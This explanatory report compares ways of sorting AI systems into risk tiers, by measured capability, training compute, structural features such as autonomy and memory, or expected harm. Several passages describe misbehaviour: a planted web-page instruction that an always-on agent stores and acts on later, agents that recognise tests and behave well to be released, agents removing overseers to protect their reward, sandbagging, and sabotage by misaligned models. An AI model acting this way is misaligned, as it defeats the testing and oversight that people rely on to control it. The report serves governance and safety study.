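# Classifying AI systems into risk tiers: structural properties or measured performance

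## What are AI risk tiers, and what can they be based on?

An AI risk tier is a class of AI systems to which a fixed set of safeguards or duties applies. A system in a low tier might need little more than documentation and activity logs. A system in a high tier might need constant monitoring and tight limits on who can use it, or might not be released to the public. AI companies use tiers in their own safety policies, and the European Union's AI Act uses them in law. Most tiers that companies apply to their strongest models depend on how well the models perform in tests. Some proposals would instead sort systems by how they are built and deployed, including whether they keep a memory, run continuously, act without approval or have access to tools.

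*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, describes tiers as categories that settle in advance which mitigations, or safeguards, apply at each level of risk. Committing in advance is useful because a company that finds a dangerous ability shortly before a launch only has to work out which tier the system belongs in, instead of devising a response under deadline pressure. Tiers also let outsiders see how much risk the company has decided to accept. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, requires developers who sign it to describe the safeguards for each tier. For most major risks, they must also define at least one tier that their model has not yet reached, so that the next set of safeguards is written down before a model needs it.

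How much risk to tolerate in each tier is a political question, and Caputo and colleagues point out that companies now mostly answer it themselves. Which facts about a system should determine its tier is a more technical question, and people who agree on how much risk is too much can still disagree about it.

### Models, systems and agents

Classifying AI systems into risk tiers first requires a definition of "AI system". For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found much confusion between the terms "model" and "system". They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In this report, "system" also covers the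 tools, memory, permissions and human oversight around the model.

The difference has already mattered in court. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court found the developers of an app called AlienChat guilty of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added caused the model to produce the material.

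*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines AI agents as software systems that contain one or more models and act within an environment. Agents act through tools, such as a web browser or a database connection. The European Commission notes that the AI Act has no legal definition of an agent, but its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models still cover agents.

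Autonomy is the extent to which a developer has designed a system to act without its user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator directs everything, while the observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The essay's central claim is that developers choose this level separately from capability, which it illustrates by taking one imaginary research agent through all five levels with the same model and tools. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before each step, and an agent that can only call a calculator may run all day unwatched.

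Memory is information that a system stores and can use in later steps or sessions, while persistence is continued operation, or continued pursuit of a goal, across time and sessions. Much of the literature uses "persistence" for both. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, uses it for retained information. Under its definition, an agent that wakes once a day is "always-on" if it acts on what it stored earlier, but an agent that runs continuously and wipes its memory between requests is not. Deleting a stored file does not stop a running process, or vice versa, so memory and persistence need different remedies.

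### Four bases for sorting

Measured performance is the most familiar basis for risk tiers. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing models. A performance threshold is the level of measured ability that moves a model into a higher tier.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds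 of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence that led to the Critical classification. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test material during training, a problem called contamination, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did well on that test too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with stronger protections, as its first model at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic's AI Safety Levels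 also tie safeguards to what a model can do.

Caputo and colleagues note that tests like these give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since a poor result may mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. Models also have "jagged" profiles, strong at one task and weak at a closely related one, and a test can happen to measure a weak one.

A regulator can also sort AI systems by the resources used to train them. *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A developer can count operations without running any tests, and can estimate the total before training starts. But computation is an imperfect proxy for ability, since better algorithms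 get more out of the same amount. That is presumably why the Act treats the number as a presumption and requires the European Commission to amend it when the technology changes.

Structural properties are features of how a system is built or deployed that an assessor can establish without scoring its performance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a scheme for organisations that build their own agents. An assessor rates the agent as low, medium or high on twelve dimensions, including how closely people supervise it, whether it can only read or can also carry out transactions, how many other systems it reaches, and what it remembers. A single high rating puts the agent in the top tier, so low ratings elsewhere cannot offset a dangerous feature. An assessor could fill in much of the form from design documents and permission settings,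 but one dimension, "blast radius", is the scale of potential harm, which requires a judgement about consequences.

The last basis is estimated harm, meaning how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Caputo and colleagues report that the nuclear and aviation industries work this way where they can. In their memo's illustration, a fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable at an 85% chance but not at 95%, and a serious harm might be acceptable at 1% but not at 5%. This is the most direct basis, because harm is what the tiers are meant to sort by, but it is also the hardest to apply. Caputo and colleagues think it suits cybersecurity, where defenders have long records of past attacks, but they doubt that anyone can yet quantify the severity of an AI system escaping human control. Where harm can't be quantified, they would base tiers on scenarios, and where scenarios don't work either,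 on capabilities.

Real schemes mix these bases. Tiers under the European Commission's code must refer to capabilities and may add risk estimates. The Commission also says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as a systemic risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) starts from capability and adds a five-step autonomy scale. The top two steps push a system towards Tier 3 even if capability alone would indicate Tier 2.

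### One model, three deployments

Suppose a company takes a single model and deploys it in three ways:

- (a) a chat assistant with no memory and no tools, which answers questions and forgets each conversation;
- (b) a coding assistant that remembers the current session, can edit files and run commands, and asks the programmer's approval before each action;
- (c) an always-on agent that runs continuously, keeps a long-term memory, holds the credentials for its owner's accounts, and acts with no approval step.

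All three deployments have the same trained parameters, so a performance test of the model alone gives one result, and all three get the same tier. A structural rule can separate them because they differ in memory, tools, permissions and oversight.

Someone might want to separate these systems because the same attack can affect each one differently. If a user pastes a web page containing a hidden malicious instruction into the chat assistant, the worst immediate result is a bad answer. Given the same page, the coding assistant may propose a harmful command, which the programmer can refuse. The always-on agent may save the instruction to memory and act on it weeks later, with real credentials. Ding and colleagues describe this kind of delayed failure, in which the poisoned record does damage after the attacker has gone.

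The comparison depends on the harm one has in mind. If the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the chat assistant could do terrible damage just by answering questions, without memory or tools.

### What can go wrong with a tier rule

A tier rule can be treated as a function. For a system *s*, let *x(s)* be the features that a classifier can observe, such as test scores, training computation or permissions. The rule *T* assigns the system the tier *T(x(s))*. Let *R(s)* be the system's actual risk, and *T\*(s)* the tier appropriate to that risk. Under a good rule, *T(x(s))* usually equals *T\*(s)*. Nobody can observe *R(s)* directly, so any claim about how often a rule errs must be based on incidents, experiments or estimates.

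A rule misclassifies a system when it assigns a different tier from the one the system's actual risk calls for. The error is a miss if the assigned tier is too low for the harm the system could do, and a false alarm if it is too high. Some misclassification follows from the choice of features alone. If two systems have the same *x*, the rule must give them the same tier, whatever their actual risks. So if the chat assistant and the always-on agent call for different tiers, a rule that uses only the model's test score gets at least one of them wrong, wherever the threshold is set. A purely structural rule has the same problem with two chat assistants when one contains a far more dangerous model.

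Measurement errors are easier to handle. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers, which lower the threshold to allow for uncertainty. If a tier should start at a score of 60 and the test can be off by five points, the threshold becomes 55. This causes more false alarms. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August 2026, when it paused internal work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls while it could still say only that the Critical level was possible.

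Gaming means changing the things a rule measures about a system to get a lower tier without lowering the risk. In the notation, a developer replaces *s* with a modified system *s′* so that *T(x(s′))* is lower than *T(x(s))* while *R(s′)* is no lower than *R(s)*. Taking the credentials away from the always-on agent would not be gaming, because it makes the agent safer and so justifies a lower tier. Adding an approval button that the owner clicks without reading would probably be gaming. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a related case in which one agent completes a risky task alone and another completes it once a user gives a simple approval. The two agents have different levels but carry similar risks in practice.

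Boundary drift is a change over time in where a tier's line lies, or in which systems fall on each side of it, without a matching change in risk. It can happen under a fixed line as more systems cross it. The experts who led the drafting of the Commission's safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would reach about 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier by then. The owner of a rule can also rewrite it, as OpenAI was doing with its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rewrite is drift only if the line moves for some reason other than risk. New software around an already released model can also make it more capable, and if nobody tests it again, its old tier becomes too low. This is a miss rather than drift,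 because the risk has changed and the line has not.

### Why compare AI with biology?

People classifying risks in biology have also had to choose what to put into *x*. Biosafety officials sort organisms into risk groups and match laboratory precautions to them in biosafety levels. Those who oversee dual-use research, meaning life sciences work that others could readily misapply to do serious harm, have also sorted by the kind of experiment and by its possible consequences. AI regulators face much the same choices between type, activity and outcome, and the choices in biology were made long enough ago to see how they turned out.

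The comparison with organisms has a major weakness, because an AI developer controls nearly every feature that a tier rule could use and can change many of them with a software update, including to get a system into a lower tier. A virus may mutate, but not in response to how it is classified. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that cap an agent's autonomy and lapse when the developer changes the agent's tools or environment. A product that gains a new tool every week could therefore need a new certificate every week. The closest case in biology is an organism that researchers have deliberately altered, whose old classification may also no longer fit.

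## How do tiers based on measured performance work?

To sort models by measured performance, a company has to get from a harm that it fears to a result that testers can report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy for doing this in September 2023, and other developers followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies and puts capability thresholds first among the elements that they share. The procedure has five steps:

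1. Describe a threat, including who would cause the harm and what stops them now.
2. State the ability that a model would need to make the harm possible.
3. Choose tests that can stand in for that ability.
4. Set a safety margin, so that the tests give a warning before a model has the ability.
5. Decide whether the model has reached the threshold, or whether the evidence rules that out.

Often the evidence is too weak to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's rule in such cases was to act as though it had, so anyone who wanted to keep a model in the lower tier had to show that it hadn't.

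### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, as Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues noted in *Levels of AGI* (2023). At first, "ASL" could mean a class of models or a set of safeguards. From October 2024 it meant only the safeguards, and Anthropic linked them to particular model abilities.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the default tier was ASL-2, which included training models to refuse harmful requests and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. A model that reached a "Capability Threshold", Anthropic's name for a performance threshold, needed some or all of ASL-3, which had one standard for deployment and another for protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was a rewrite that still has capability thresholds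 but no fixed lists of controls for future levels.

### A biological-weapons threshold

A model reached the CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic feared that such a model would greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

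CBRN-3 is about a difference, which the field calls uplift. Anthropic compared what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. If *p* is an attacker's chance of success, then

uplift = *p*(with the model) − *p*(with 2023 resources).

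The policy set no figure for how much uplift was "significant". Anthropic admitted that it was unsure where to set the threshold and that the comparison was hard to make in practice. It kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

Testers can't give a group of students a year to build a weapon, so they test parts of the work separately. OpenAI describes biological tests that follow five stages: forming the idea, acquiring an agent, growing it, formulating it and releasing it. Experts write the questions, some of which are about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI may also commission studies in real laboratories. Each test covers only part of the ability, and a model that answers written questions well might still be little help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

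Testers also have to bring out everything the model can do, which the field calls elicitation. Anthropic tested versions without safety training because it assumed that attackers might steal the model or find a jailbreak, a way of getting past its refusals. It also considered how much an attacker could gain from extra training, expert prompting and scaffolding, software that helps a model work through a task. But its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

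The safety margin has to allow for whatever the testers missed and for improvement before the next round of tests. Anthropic measured improvement in "effective compute", where a fourfold increase is the performance gain expected from four times the training computation. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer. If a company repeats its tests at every fourfold increase, a model that is sixfold below the threshold at one round will be below it by a factor of only 1.5 (6/4) just before the next. Only that remainder is left to cover poor elicitation. Anthropic found that its methods could not support confident predictions about a buffer, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish one. Its 2024 policy replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts.

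Staff wrote a report arguing that the model was far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then shared it with the board and an outside trust. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period when it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but also could not rule out that they had reached it.

A model at CBRN-3 had to meet both ASL-3 standards, one for deployment and one for security. Before a general release, Anthropic had to show that people with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. It also had to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against a state programme that singled out Anthropic. It could leave such states out because further tests were supposed to confirm that the model would not add much to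 what they could already do. These tests checked for CBRN-4, the ability to raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons team. If the tests failed to detect that ability, the security standard would also be too weak.

### An AI-research threshold

A model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic worried that, even without a malicious outsider, automated research could speed up AI progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models, and a model with misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend) could sabotage work inside the company. A model at this threshold therefore needed the ASL-3 security standard and a written argument explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks from misalignment. It did not automatically need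 the ASL-3 deployment standard, which is mainly about misuse by customers.

Anthropic mainly tested for an easier ability, which it called a checkpoint. To pass, a model had to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Any model able to replace a researcher should be able to do these tasks, so a model that can't do them is below the threshold. A model that can do them may still fall short of a junior researcher, by a little or a lot.

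The checkpoint was useful while models failed it. By February 2026, Anthropic was relying much more on judgement. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, rather than depend on those assessments alone. This seems a sensible response to a test that no longer distinguishes models above the threshold from those below it, but it also means the threshold no longer determined which safeguards applied.

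A model would reach the next threshold up, AI R&D-5, if it caused two years of AI progress in one. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying growth in computation (4.2), better algorithms (2.8) and improvements after training (3). Two years of growth at that rate is a 35² ≈ 1,200-fold increase, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. This figure is much less exact than it looks, because the factor for improvements after training was an informal guess. If it were 2 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to about 550.

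### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) both set thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical |
| Biological weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people | Tracked: material risk of attacks with significant harm. Critical: added expected harm on a severe scale. Both concern help to attackers with low to medium resources |
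| AI research | High: worth a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Critical, in two steps: use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress; the model can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost |
| Early warning | Preset scores on automated tests | "Alert thresholds" meant to trip before a model reaches a Critical level |

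Companies use the same label for different levels of risk. OpenAI reserves "Critical" for threats with no real precedent, while Google DeepMind's Critical level for biology is closer to OpenAI's High. The companies also use different baselines for biological uplift. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic compared against the internet of 2023. In principle, a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if the companies agreed on what it can do.

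OpenAI also restricts its main categories to risks that it can measure and that are severe, meaning they could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information, and it dropped persuasion because the harms did not fit its definition of severe. Google DeepMind has a Critical level for harmful manipulation, although it calls the level exploratory. Some risks may therefore have no tier only because nobody has built a good test for them.

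Both companies use judgement as well as test scores. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the automated results with other evidence and can order deeper studies, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Google DeepMind analyses a model more closely when it reaches an alert threshold, and may reset the alert if the model is still far from the Critical level. Using judgement lets assessors correct for a bad test, but makes the decisions hard for outsiders to check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's document gives no details of the tests.

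Google DeepMind gathers evidence differently for AI research than for weapons. Its weapons tests have to be conservative because attackers might put far more effort into getting dangerous help from a model than the company's testers do. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than it does at using models for AI research, so it can look at how much its models have sped up its own work. This is closer to observing the outcome than to testing for an ability.

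Both frameworks include structural properties, mostly after the company has set a model's capability level. OpenAI may reassess an existing model when it allows outside fine-tuning (further training) or adds significant new features. Its possible safeguards against a misaligned model include restricted permissions and a design that stops the model from running long enough to cause harm. Google DeepMind considers how widely it will deploy a model when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model with few permissions may therefore need fewer other safeguards, but its capability level stays the same.

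Astra tested this arrangement in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. The framework called for halting development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI allowed some Astra training under stricter controls and kept much of the other work paused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and promised to revise the framework to better reflect the environments in which its models operate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups safeguards by whether a model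 is in research, internal use or public release.

### The case for sorting by ability

The case for basing tiers on measured performance is clearest when the threat is misuse, such as a chat assistant guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Uplift tests give a better estimate of how much the model would help the novice than any list of design features could.

Unlike most facts about a model, a low level of ability is also reassuring however the model is used. A model that cannot help with a weapon at all will not help as a chat assistant, as an agent or after a thief has copied it. Google DeepMind accepts the risk from models below all its capability levels for this reason, and one set of tests can clear thousands of products. The argument depends on good elicitation. High ability doesn't show that a model will do harm, since a very capable model may do none in a well-guarded deployment.

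Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a more general argument. They compared nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most tasks at least as well as a person, and concluded that a definition should "focus on capabilities, not processes". They argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world. Their scale therefore ranks systems against skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. A developer could replace a model's whole architecture without changing its rank.

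This is a good argument against basing levels on theories of machine minds, but a weak one against structural tiers. Morris and colleagues exclude "processes" such as human-like understanding and consciousness, which nobody has an agreed way to measure. But an assessor can look up a system's tool access and approval steps.

Morris and colleagues also don't think capability alone determines risk, and they expect a better assessment from considering capability and autonomy together. Their separate scale of autonomy has six levels, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but designers may choose a lower one for safety. Morris and colleagues also warn that users may not get the performance that a system shows in tests. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might only be Competent in practice because most people found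 it too hard to write good prompts.

### The Oxford objections and tiers by expected harm

Caputo and colleagues write in a June 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that capability tests became the default because they are relatively simple to run and spare companies the uncertain work of estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

Two of the memo's objections, that models' abilities are uneven and that test results are only lower bounds, matter most when a company wants to show that a model is below a threshold. A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, and a company needs low scores to keep a model in a lower tier. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that test results are only lower bounds. It also lists "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in tests than in real use, as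 a topic for research.

The memo's third objection is that capability tests do not capture how much harm would follow if safeguards failed. It adds elsewhere that risk models should cover what happens after deployment, including how skilled the users are and what threats already exist. Caputo and colleagues would therefore base tiers on expected harm where they can. Assessors would start from the model's characteristics and trace the steps by which these could lead to damage. A simple version for misuse might be

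expected harm per year = *N* × *b* × *q* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *b* the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, *q* the chance of then succeeding with the model's help, and *D* the damage from a success. A capability test mostly informs *q*. Take some invented numbers: 100 attempts a year, a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 2% chance of success after that. This gives 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every fifty years. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that works half the time, the rate rises to one a year, although the model is no more capable than before.

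A company can also use expected harm to choose safeguards. In what Caputo and colleagues call a risk budget, assessors estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk and what it costs, and the company picks any combination that brings the total risk down to an acceptable tier. A regulator that didn't trust companies to make this trade-off could instead require particular safeguards in each tier, which would give companies less flexibility.

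The numbers needed to set these tiers can be hard to find. An AI company can test its own safeguards, but it is poorly placed to survey terrorist groups, and Caputo and colleagues think governments would have to supply estimates about such groups. Cybersecurity risk should be easier to estimate, because attackers will probably breach weak targets before well-defended ones, and reports of minor attacks will show how the risk is changing. For harms that are hard to quantify, the memo suggests tiers based on scenarios. A scenario that came fully true would define the top tier, and partial signs of it would define the lower ones.

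Caputo and colleagues still expect capability tests to remain the baseline. One reason, which follows from their argument, is that attackers can currently remove or bypass many safeguards. When a model's safeguards offer little resistance, *b* is close to 1, and adding more safeguards of the same kind barely changes the expected harm. A sufficiently capable model might then belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards its developer applied.

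## How do tiers based on structural properties work?

Sorting systems by performance only works if tests can show what a system would do. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests are unlikely to show this for sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. It proposes that regulators instead look at what kind of system a developer is building, and forbid long-term planning agents above a certain level of ability. If this is right, performance tests fail for the systems where a mistake would be worst, which makes this the strongest argument for structural tiers.

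### Agents that nobody can safely test

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues call these systems long-term planning agents. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan it expects to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen discussed this definition in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. The main examples today come from reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward.

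Cohen's short version of the argument has two premises. The first is that an advanced reinforcement learning agent will probably be very good at maximising its reward. The second is that maximising reward over a long period means removing threats to it, including people who can withhold the reward or switch off the agent. So an agent that could take control away from people would probably do so. The full argument needs more assumptions, such as that the agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person can, and that some course of action would let it take over.

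If testers give the agent a real opportunity to escape, it may take it, but if the opportunity is fake, a capable enough agent may recognise the test and behave well in order to be released. Cohen points out that researchers could spend years showing that fake opportunities fool the best agents of the day, and none of that evidence would apply to the first agent that recognised them. A dangerous agent pretending to be safe would get the same test result as a safe one, so no performance threshold could separate them.

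The case against testing depends only on some agents behaving differently when they recognise a test. This is a much weaker assumption than the claim that advanced agents will try to take over.

Facts about training might distinguish agents that tests cannot tell apart. Cohen thinks that a system trained purely to imitate people would be safe in this respect however capable it became. He also designed a "boxed" agent that works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it gets before the door opens. Such an agent might understand the outside world well, but changing it would not increase the agent's reward. A developer knows which of these it is building without running a test. Today's language models are harder to classify because they combine imitation with reinforcement learning. In 2024 Cohen counted them as reinforcement learners, though not very strong ones.

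The proposal still has to take capability into account, because a program that plans a warehouse's deliveries for the coming year might meet the definition, and nobody wants to ban it. Cohen would have regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate the resources and type of training needed to produce them. He suggests training computation as a rough proxy. The resulting structural rule, with its computation threshold, would stop some harmless agents. Cohen accepts this because he doubts that anyone can soon define the dangerous ones precisely.

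*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites Cohen for the claim that AIs capable of long-term planning are particularly dangerous, because taking control of humanity would require a complex, long-term plan. This claim is about ability, which testers can measure by giving a system longer and longer tasks. Long-term planning is therefore a structural property when a developer designs a system for it, but a measured one when it appears in a general-purpose model that nobody designed to plan.

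### Counting the steps an agent takes alone

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, shares the worry about long-term planning but thinks training computation is a poor proxy for it. Many agents get much of their ability from computation that they do while working, such as searching through possible plans, and a limit on training misses this. Limiting the working computation has its own problems:

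- Several people can run the same randomised search at once, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut.
- An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it is unclear where a run ends.
- An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent can take before it has to involve a person. Developers choose which actions are available, so they can leave out any that are dangerous on their own, such as launching a nuclear weapon. What remains is the danger that a long sequence of individually harmless actions adds up to something catastrophic. In its simplest form, the rule is:

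agents may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions have very low risk.

A developer would send the regulator a list of permitted actions, the limit *T* with an explanation of how to count actions toward it, and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, rather than every word a model generates. For several agents working together, the count would cover all their linked actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by accident.

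The limit itself is a structural property that an assessor could read from the agent's settings, but the evidence for raising it is much less reliable. An agent with 10 possible actions has 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, so a regulator could check only a sample. A sample can easily miss a rare disaster. If one run in a million ends in catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 runs will all go well. Osogami also notes that an agent might act harmlessly until a preset date after its deployment. The evidence for longer limits is therefore open to the same objection that Cohen and colleagues raise against testing. A fixed limit would still have some value, since it guarantees that a person gets a chance to intervene every *T* actions.

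### Sorting by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role, so assigning a level doesn't require counting actions. In the essay's example, a research agent writes a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The levels are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the agent can't open an article.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | When the agent can't open an article |
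|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | The user is choosing the articles and deals with it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | The agent reports the problem, and the user decides whether to get the article |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, after asking for comments | The agent asks for sign-in details if only the user has them |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | The agent asks for a password at a login page, and otherwise skips the article |
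| 5 | Observer | The agent | The agent finds a way around the problem or changes its plan |

The user also loses control in other ways as the level rises. A level 2 user can take over the agent's work at any time. A level 3 user may not be able to, and has to send comments and wait for the agent to respond.

The essay distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Giving an agent more tools increases its agency, while removing an approval step increases its autonomy. Developers can change either one without changing the other, so a regulator could limit them separately, for example by letting an agent keep all its tools but limiting its autonomy to level 2.

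These levels are not yet risk tiers because they have no fixed safeguards attached. Even the essay's proposed certificates don't specify what should be required of an agent at each level. The definition of "user" would also cause problems in a law because it allows the user to be another AI agent. An agent that takes every instruction from a second agent could be at level 1 with no person watching either of them. A regulator that cares about human oversight would have to apply the levels to the whole system rather than to each agent.

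### Reading agency from a model's internal activity

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, use "agency" differently, for a set of tendencies in how a system behaves. They propose three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, for example by always favouring one kind of solution whatever the task requires.
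- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

Boddy and Joseph propose to estimate these dimensions with linear probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. Developers would record that activity while the model works through many-step scenarios, and train one probe for each dimension. They could then raise or lower a dimension by adding a matching pattern to the activity. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". In an earlier experiment, other researchers used the same technique to find and change a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social class.

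A model's internal activity might be harder to disguise than its answers, which could help with the testing problem that Cohen and colleagues describe. But nobody has yet shown that the sliders work. Boddy and Joseph present no experiments and acknowledge that their approach needs validation across different agents and uses. A tendency to keep pursuing a goal may also be much harder to find inside a model than an estimate of the user's age. A probe could easily pick up something that merely correlates with persistence in the training scenarios, such as task difficulty.

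If the probes worked, regulators could cap each dimension, with stricter caps for sensitive uses, and insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. All of this would require access to the model's internals, so outsiders could not do it for a closed model without its developer's cooperation.

### Counting several properties at once

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, uses autonomy as one of three factors. Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) asks whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The number of strengths gives its tier, from 0 to 3:

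- Tier 0 has no duties.
- Tier 1 requires safety audits before deployment.
- Tier 2 requires the developer to register before training, and to show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level.
- Tier 3 requires a government to approve the developer's safety plan before training. Before deployment, the developer must prove mathematically that the system meets its specifications, including that people can always switch it off.

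A fifth tier bans any system that uses more than 10²⁷ operations for training or 10²⁰ per second when running, until countries agree to lift the cap.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is in tier 1 because it is superhuman at one task but neither general nor autonomous. OpenAI's o3, a general model that could answer PhD-level science questions, is in tier 2.

The Future of Life Institute's tiers mostly sort systems by performance. The institute defines strong intelligence as matching human experts, which an assessor can only establish with tests. Generality includes the ability to do tasks the developer did not train the system for, which also requires tests. Even strong autonomy depends on whether a system is "able to" carry out many-step tasks or complex actions without significant human oversight.

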